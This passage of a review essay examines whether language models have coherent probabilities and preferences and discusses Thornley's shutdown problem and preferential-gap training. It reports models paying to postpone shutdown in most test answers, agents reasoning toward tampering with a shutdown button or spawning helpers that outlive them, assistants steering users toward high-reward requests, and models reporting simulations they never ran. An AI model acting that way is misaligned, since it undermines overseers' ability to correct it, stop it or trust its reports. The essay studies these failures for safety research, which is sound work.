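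The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The higher figure is about what a trader could make from someone who assigns a probability of 0.8 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. The lower figure is too large to be a rounding error, since rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

More coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because incoherence itself worsens accuracy. If a model's prices lie 0.2 away from the nearest coherent set, some coherent forecast is certain to have a better total Brier score, by at least 0.04 over the 14 questions, or 0.003 per question. But the most and least accurate models differed by 0.019 per question, so incoherence of that size guarantees only a fraction of the gap. The rest presumably reflects some skill that improves both coherence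 and accuracy, such as counting past returns correctly.

Despite the correlation, the newest models were not the most coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did better than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the models may have used very different amounts of reasoning on the questions.

They then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, and small changes had large effects:

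- Adding an irrelevant note from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning" or a remark about a phone battery at 70%, usually made the forecasts less coherent, in the worst cases by a factor of about ten.
- Telling the model how many past returns fell in each range made it more coherent, but instructing it to count them itself and then apply judgement made it much less so.
- Asking about two stocks or several days together, which adds logical links between the questions, raised the guaranteed profit.
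- Asking all 14 questions at once cut the profit almost to the level that rounding would produce.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so randomness doesn't explain these failures. Consistent incoherence would be more useful to a trader than random slips, since he could prepare his bets in advance.

Daniel Paleka and colleagues had already tested forecasts against selected consistency rules in 2025, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. According to Andrews and Sarkar, they too found that more coherent models tend to be more accurate, and showed how to improve an incoherent set of forecasts whatever the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar also check everything that coherence requires for a given set of questions. Checking opinions in pairs is not enough, as with the three voters. Also in 2025, Alina Chadwick, Anson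 Kahng and Jens Kipper proposed repairs for models open to Dutch books and money pumps.

### One conversation or many

Asking everything at once also seems to improve coherence on a wider range of questions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events in politics, business and entertainment, using 30 groups of related questions. The groups tested three rules: probabilities must add up correctly, a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than half the groups were open to a Dutch book for nearly every model and rule. In a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

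So these models can apply the rules to answers in their context, but they have no record of what they said in separate chats, and those answers may conflict. Whether to call this incoherence depends on what counts as the agent. Each conversation may be nearly coherent by itself, but a company that answers thousands of customers with one model could lose money to a trader who opens two chats and exploits the differences between their answers.

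Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models revise their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. They invented eight classes of protein and gave the models all the information needed to apply Bayes's rule to a series of measurements. Without reasoning, all five models soon drifted far from the correct probabilities. With reasoning, the newer ones came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that required simulation, models sometimes reported results from simulations they hadn't run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal calculation once it could execute code. More capable systems were clearly more coherent in these tests, though the problems were fully specified and could be solved with a method retrieved from memory.

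### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a different question. When a capable model fails, does it fail the same way each time, as if pursuing the wrong goal, or differently each time? They divide the average error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

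Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that says 9 half the time and 11 the other half has an average squared error of 1, all of it from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. The second model is much more accurate, but it scores as completely incoherent. Error-incoherence can therefore rise simply because bias has shrunk faster than variance.

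Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. A larger share of the error was random on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were more random than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

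Model size had mixed effects. Within Qwen3, larger models were less random on easy questions but equally or more random on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the target, but bias fell faster with size than variance did.

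From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a harmful goal. That prediction goes well beyond the data. When a model is trying to answer an exam question correctly, bias measures how far it misses the right answer, not whether it has other goals. A model that consistently flatters its users could still make random mistakes in physics. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They don't think their tasks involved badly specified training goals, and they worry that with such goals, bias would come to dominate as models improve.

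The link with length is also hard to interpret, because a model may write more as a result of its reasoning having already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share of their errors fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also reduced this share, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average its attempts.

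### Where the studies disagree

Mazeika and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues do disagree about whether larger models are more coherent, since both asked for forced choices over much the same outcomes. Neither result is decisive. The 23 models in the first study differ in age and training as well as size, and range from weak to strong, so coherence could rise steeply among the weaker models and level off among the stronger ones. In the second study, the main comparison of sizes within one family is between three versions of GPT-5.4. That is enough to refute a simple rule that bigger models are more coherent, but not to establish that size never matters. A fair test would run both methods on the same models and report the results for each order of presentation before averaging them.

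The findings about reasoning are compatible because the studies compared different things. Tak and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues compared models that reasoned with models that didn't. Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts by models that were all reasoning, and counted random mistakes, which don't necessarily violate any axiom. Reasoning could therefore make a model's preferences more consistent even if its longest attempts were still its most erratic.

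There is good evidence that newer models with reasoning can satisfy the axioms when they see the related questions together. There is much weaker evidence that the answers they give separately are coming to fit a single set of preferences and probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast depends on something closer to the second claim, because an agent that works for weeks will face related choices far apart in time and in different words. These experiments are also an incomplete test of his forecast, because the models faced no consequences for incoherent answers and so had no losses to notice or avoid.

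### A test on long tasks

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure losses in work that takes an agent thousands of steps. They could give a current frontier model a budget and a written goal, have it run a simulated wholesale business, and place traps throughout the work. One supplier might offer a series of swaps that leaves the model with its original goods, minus a fee. Two insurance contracts, offered hundreds of steps apart, might together guarantee a loss to anyone who buys both. The researchers would specify in advance that only goods and money count as outcomes, so that nobody could later attribute a loss to a preference for trading itself.

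Researchers would also need to run each task many times, because the total loss alone doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistakes on every run. Suppose there are 50 traps that each lose a model $20, and two models each lose $200 on average. If one falls into the same ten traps every time, it has stable preferences that a trader could learn to exploit. If the other falls into a different ten each time, it is making slips, which better checking might catch.

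The comparison should cover several sizes and several generations of one model family, with the same limits on reasoning. Each model should be tested with and without a searchable record of its earlier decisions. If optimisation removes incoherence in general, losses should fall with capability even in traps unlike those in training, and should stay low as the task gets longer. If Hägele and colleagues are right about long sequences of actions, slips should make up a larger share of the losses in longer tasks. If losses are small with the record but large without it, the coherence depends on the record as well as the model.

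The same experiment could show whether agents correct themselves when incoherence costs them money, as people did with preference reversals. Single questions cannot show this, but researchers could repeat each kind of trap within a run to see whether a model that has lost $20 to a circle of swaps refuses the next one, and whether it also refuses one in another part of the business.

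## Whether AI systems should be built to satisfy the axioms

Developers can influence whether an AI system becomes coherent. They can measure a model's violations of the axioms during training and penalise them, or they can deliberately train a model to break an axiom. Someone then has to decide which axioms to include in the model's specification.

### Penalties without an answer key

Developers usually train a model by comparing its answers with correct ones or by asking people which answers they like. Neither method helps much with a question such as how likely a war is in 2040. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) uses representation theorems to propose penalties that a developer can calculate from the model's own answers. If the answers satisfy every condition in such a theorem, no further test of the same answers could show them to be irrational by that standard. Savage's axioms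 cover every conceivable act, but a developer has only a finite number of answers, so Andrews uses three theorems about finite sets.

The first is de Finetti's, and the penalty is the model's largest sure loss per dollar staked on its probabilities for several related events. To calculate it, the developer needs to know how the events are related, but not which of them happened.

The second theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, concerns purchases. Suppose a model buys fruit for a café and spends $10 on each of two days.

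| | Apple | Pear | Basket bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $8 |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 |

On Monday the model could have bought Tuesday's basket and two extra pears, so it seems to prefer Monday's basket. On Tuesday it could have bought Monday's basket and two extra apples, so it seems to prefer Tuesday's. No utility function that always ranks more fruit above less fits both purchases. Afriat proved that such a function fits a set of purchases if and only if the set contains no cycle of this kind, of any length.

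An efficiency index measures how serious a circle is. The developer counts a basket as rejected only if it would have cost no more than some fraction of the budget, and lowers that fraction until the circle disappears. Here that happens at 80%, because each rejected basket cost $8 out of $10. The index is therefore 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. If one of the rejected baskets had cost $9, the index would be 0.9, since breaking one link is enough to break the circle. (If one had cost exactly $10, the index would be 1 despite the violation. Andrews avoids this by drawing prices at random, so that exact ties almost never occur.)

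Andrews reports that in a 2023 test of this kind by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5's average index was above 0.997 for every kind of purchase, better than people score in comparable experiments. But the test used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which makes circular choices easier to avoid.

A model could pass both tests and still not use its probabilities when it chooses. The third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015), covers beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model buys tickets that pay $1 if Saturday is wet and tickets that pay $1 if it is dry, and gets no new forecast between two rounds:

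- in the first round, wet tickets cost 60 cents and dry ones 40, and it spends $10 on 12 wet and 7 dry;
- in the second, both cost 50 cents, and it spends $20 on 19 wet and 21 dry.

These purchases pass Afriat's test, because the second basket would have cost $19.80 in the first round, when the model had only $10. But no single probability of rain can explain both purchases if an extra dollar is never worth more to an agent when it is richer. Under that assumption, an agent that gave rain a 60% chance could do no better in the first round than to buy equal numbers of wet and dry tickets. Buying more wet tickets at those prices implies a probability of at least 60%, and buying more dry ones in the second round implies at most 50%.

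Echenique and Saito's condition rules out every conflict of this sort, over any number of rounds and outcomes. Choices meet it if and only if they maximise expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function of that shape. Andrews adds an index for this test too. In the example above, treating 19 and 21 as equal would remove the conflict, so the index is 19/21, or about 0.90. He found no published test of this kind on a language model.

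### Training a model against a trader

Dragonevskiy gives a reason to think that ordinary training will leave some incoherence in a model of any size. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time, and the second writes informally 80% of the time. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. If the model trades at these probabilities, a trader can buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true for 20 cents after an informal question, sell it back for 80 cents after a formal one, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. Both answers correctly predict the training text. They are a fault only in an assistant, because its opinion shouldn't depend on the style of the question, and nothing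 in ordinary training compares the two answers.

Dragonevskiy trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer factual questions, and penalised it by the profit a trader could make by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats, one in Russian and one in English. In the first experiment, this nearly eliminated the sure loss on negations, but two of the four runs failed. He found models that became coherent by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, and models that did so by giving confident answers that agreed with one another but had nothing to do with the truth.

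He then added a Brier score on claims with known answers and ran the training ten times.

| Average result | Before training | Facts only | With trader and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss on a claim and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Sure loss between question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 91% |

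Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but no more coherent. Training with the Brier score alone reduced the loss on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the disagreement between formats, so the improvement in agreement between formats came from the trader. The gains also carried over, slightly reduced, to a new way of phrasing negation in a second model family.

After one training run in four, a model with 7 billion parameters answered factual questions barely better than guessing. Four short runs with other settings avoided this, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to be conclusive. Before this training, the model had a sure loss close to zero on most questions, but it was also almost certain of nearly every answer, so some of its apparent coherence was overconfidence. The training also does not correct false beliefs, since false beliefs can be perfectly coherent.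 Dragonevskiy worked alone, without outside review, and generated his questions from templates.

The failed runs are relevant to Andrews's proposal because they show that a model with no true answers to learn from can satisfy a penalty by becoming useless, even if the penalty itself needs no answer key. Andrews himself presents the penalties as a supplement to other training.

### Trusting a system in new situations

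Another argument for coherence is that a developer can test an AI system in a few thousand situations, but its users will put it in millions of others. The tests are informative about those other situations only if the system's values hold there too.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling system puts patients' privacy above speed, and speed above cost. If its preferences are transitive, the hospital can predict without a test that the system will put privacy above cost. If the system instead puts cost above privacy, the hospital can't tell from these three comparisons what it will do when one decision involves all three. If the system also satisfies the remaining axioms, the hospital can predict many more of its choices from a few measurements, just as the traveller's utility for Bangkok was enough to predict all her choices between lotteries over the three cities.

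Predictability is a good reason to want a system's values to fit together, but it doesn't require the system to maximize expected utility. Buchak's cautious agent violates independence and is just as predictable to anyone who knows how it weights its chances. We also can't infer from coherence how a system values outcomes that nobody asked about. Many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices, and some of them may disagree sharply about important choices outside that set. If a hospital never tested its system on a choice between privacy and a patient's life, the transitivity of the system's other answers doesn't show which it would choose.

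Andrews says that coherence is not enough for good behaviour. A model with absurd probabilities and a terrible utility function could still satisfy every axiom, and his penalties would all be zero. If a system has terrible aims, coherence may even make things worse for everyone else, because the system would pursue those aims more consistently.

### Complete preferences and the off switch

If a system's aims turn out to be bad, its operators will want to switch it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems, all of which assume that the agent has complete preferences. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when they have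 to give up something they value to do so.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out further conditions behind one of the results. Among them are that:

- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive;
- it is indifferent when probability moves between parts of a gamble that it finds equally good;
- it plans by backward induction;
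- it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

An agent like this decides whether to tamper with its shutdown button by comparing the gambles that each choice leads to. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between them, and completeness makes that rare. Suppose a machine that writes reports is indifferent between finishing 10 and stopping tonight, and finishing 12 and stopping tomorrow. It would then prefer to keep running if it could finish 13 by tomorrow, and to stop tonight if it could finish only 11. It is indifferent only at 12, so at any other number it has a reason to interfere with the button. According to *The Shutdown Problem*, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button.

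A designer could reject one of the other conditions instead, for example by making the machine care about tampering in its own right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a solution that also gives up continuity. It ranks obedience to a shutdown instruction infinitely above the task, so that no amount of good work can outweigh disobeying. The drawback is that such a machine would give up any amount of work to make it very slightly less likely that it misses an instruction, like the agent who pays a penny to avoid the tiniest risk, so it might spend the day checking the button's wiring.

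### Gaps between runs of different lengths

Thornley proposes giving up completeness only where it causes trouble. He calls a full history of what an agent does until shutdown a trajectory, and wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The report-writing machine should prefer 12 reports by tomorrow to 11 by tomorrow. But it should have a preferential gap between any run that ends tonight and any run that ends tomorrow, so that adding a report to one of them doesn't make the machine prefer it.

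Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that such preferences, together with other conditions, make an agent neutral, which roughly means that the agent won't accept worse results in order to make one shutdown time more likely than another. Suppose a model is summarising a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It can divert effort to change these chances to 25% and 75%, but its work would then score only 1 or 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises the expected score will do it. A neutral agent won't, because it compares the scores for each shutdown time separately, and diverting effort lowers both.

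To train such an agent, Thornley and his colleagues define a preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Their reward encourages random choice between lengths by making each length worth less the more often the agent has already used it. The agent faces the same task many times, and its reward for a run is

λ^(n − m) × (its score ÷ the best possible score for that length),

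where λ is a number below 1, n is how often it has already chosen that length, and m is how often it would have done so by using every length equally. Say λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one three times and the long one once. A perfect short run now earns 0.9¹ = 0.90, and a perfect long run earns 0.9⁻¹ = 1.11. The agent can't tell from what it sees how many attempts it has made, so it can't simply take turns. It does best by choosing a length at random and then working as well as it can within it.

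Thornley et al. first tried this on simple agents that moved around a grid, as described in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended it to neural networks on larger sets of grids and to language models. In April they reported nearly perfect results for a language model, but they later found that the order of the options had partly caused these results. In October they published new experiments with four larger models, random option order and some reasoning before each answer.

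In the grids, agents trained with the new reward varied their shutdown times, whereas ordinary agents almost never did. They also collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinary agents. In new kinds of task, the language models chose fairly randomly between shutdown times and still almost always picked the better piece of work at each length.

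The harder test, which was not part of the agents' training, was whether they would refuse to pay for a later shutdown, as in the legal example. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports the share of answers in which they paid.

| | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small gains, ordinary reward | Small gains, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
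| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training helped in every case, but all four models still paid in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test. The improvement doesn't seem to come from the models answering more randomly. Randomness would pull the figures towards 50%, and Qwen fell below that on the test with small gains. The models also still refused to pay at least 92% of the time when paying lowered the expected score as well. But a model that pays to postpone its shutdown two times out of three is far from neutral, and these models were only answering multiple-choice questions about imagined tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tests models more realistically by inserting shutdown requests into records of agents at work.

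### Whether such an agent would be useful and stay neutral

An agent that picks its stopping time at random seems likely to be less useful than one that picks the best time. In one training question, a model could produce an analysis scoring 5 by an early shutdown or 9 by a late one. A perfectly trained model picks each equally often and so averages 7, although it could score 9 every time. The experiments count this as full usefulness because they compare each answer with the best one possible for the shutdown time the model chose.

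Thornley replies that in practice an agent will seldom be able to set its shutdown time without giving something up, and that a neutral agent will do its job well for however long it runs. Nobody has yet tested this claim on unconditional performance. It could be false for a delivery robot that has to detour to recharge. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, the robot may refuse to lose time on the detour just to keep running. The designer could count only the button as a shutdown, but then she has to make sure that the robot also counts only the button.

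The gaps could also close. Critics worry that an agent's past choices will make it behave as if it had a complete ranking, as with the employee who couldn't weigh pay against holiday. Thornley's design is less vulnerable to this than the employee, because runs of equal length form the kind of separate groups for which Petersen proved a limit on the effect. Gambles over several lengths don't divide as neatly into groups. Later training is a more immediate danger. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced Qwen's randomness between shutdown times from 0.23 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is an even split, so a company that installed the gaps and then trained for high scores might remove them without noticing.

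An agent might also create other agents that outlive it. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that a neutral agent would do this if it looked worthwhile for every possible shutdown time. It responds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing. The point about copies fails if the agent uses a different model as its helper, which is easy when other models are available.

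Thornley intends the gaps as a safeguard in case a system's other preferences are bad. They are worth having only if developers can instil them more reliably than good preferences. He expects they can, because anyone can observe when a run ended and reward the system accurately, but this is still a hypothesis.

### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object more generally to expected utility as a standard for AI. They draw on three arguments covered earlier: rationality doesn't require completeness, maximising can take too much computation, and almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. They add two reasons a designer might not want a fully coherent system even if she could build one.

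One reason to build an AI system with incomplete preferences is to represent its users faithfully. Someone may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music. An AI adviser that formed complete preferences on her behalf would rank them anyway, and could steer her towards one before she had formed a view.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue from safety, generalising Thornley's idea. Suppose an assistant typically earns 9 points for writing a summary and 4 for fixing a program. If it maximises its total, it has a reason to talk users into asking for summaries. Making the reward depend on the request doesn't help, because the assistant still compares requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it complete preferences within any fixed sequence of requests, but preferential gaps between different sequences. The assistant would then try to fix the program well and have no reason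 to prefer a different request. They admit that nobody knows how to build this at scale, and they don't claim that a globally coherent system could never be safe.

Their deeper objection is that expected utility theory provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable. They would align the system with standards for its role, such as what makes a good assistant, instead of with a person's preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. A tax adviser, for example, should refuse to help with fraud however much the client wants it. This is a sensible account of what people expect from advisers, but negotiated standards can conflict. An assistant told to put privacy above speed, speed above cost and cost above privacy has no usable instructions, so the role still needs some coherence. Andrews's proposal is closer to this than it first appears. He recommends giving the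 model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities in different roles.

### Which axioms each aim needs

The two sides mostly want coherence for different things.

| Aim | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable probabilities | The laws of probability, and some true answers to learn from | Axioms about preferences between outcomes |
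| Predictable values | Transitivity, and completeness among the outcomes that matter; independence and continuity to predict gambles from a few measurements | Completeness across unrelated roles; independence, if the system follows another known rule |
| Willingness to be shut down, on Thornley's design | Preferences between runs of equal length, and a habit of comparing gambles one length at a time | Completeness between runs of different lengths, which has to fail |

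A developer can aim for coherent forecasts, non-circular preferences about the quality of a report, and Thornley's preferential gaps all at once, because his proposal doesn't require giving up either of the first two. But she has to be careful about which inconsistencies she penalises. Suppose she gives a system a budget to divide between running time and quality of work, and tests its choices with Afriat's theorem. A system with Thornley's gaps would choose its running time at random, so its choices would sometimes be circular and its efficiency index would fall below 1. If she penalised that, she would be training the system to trade quality of work against staying switched on at a fixed rate.
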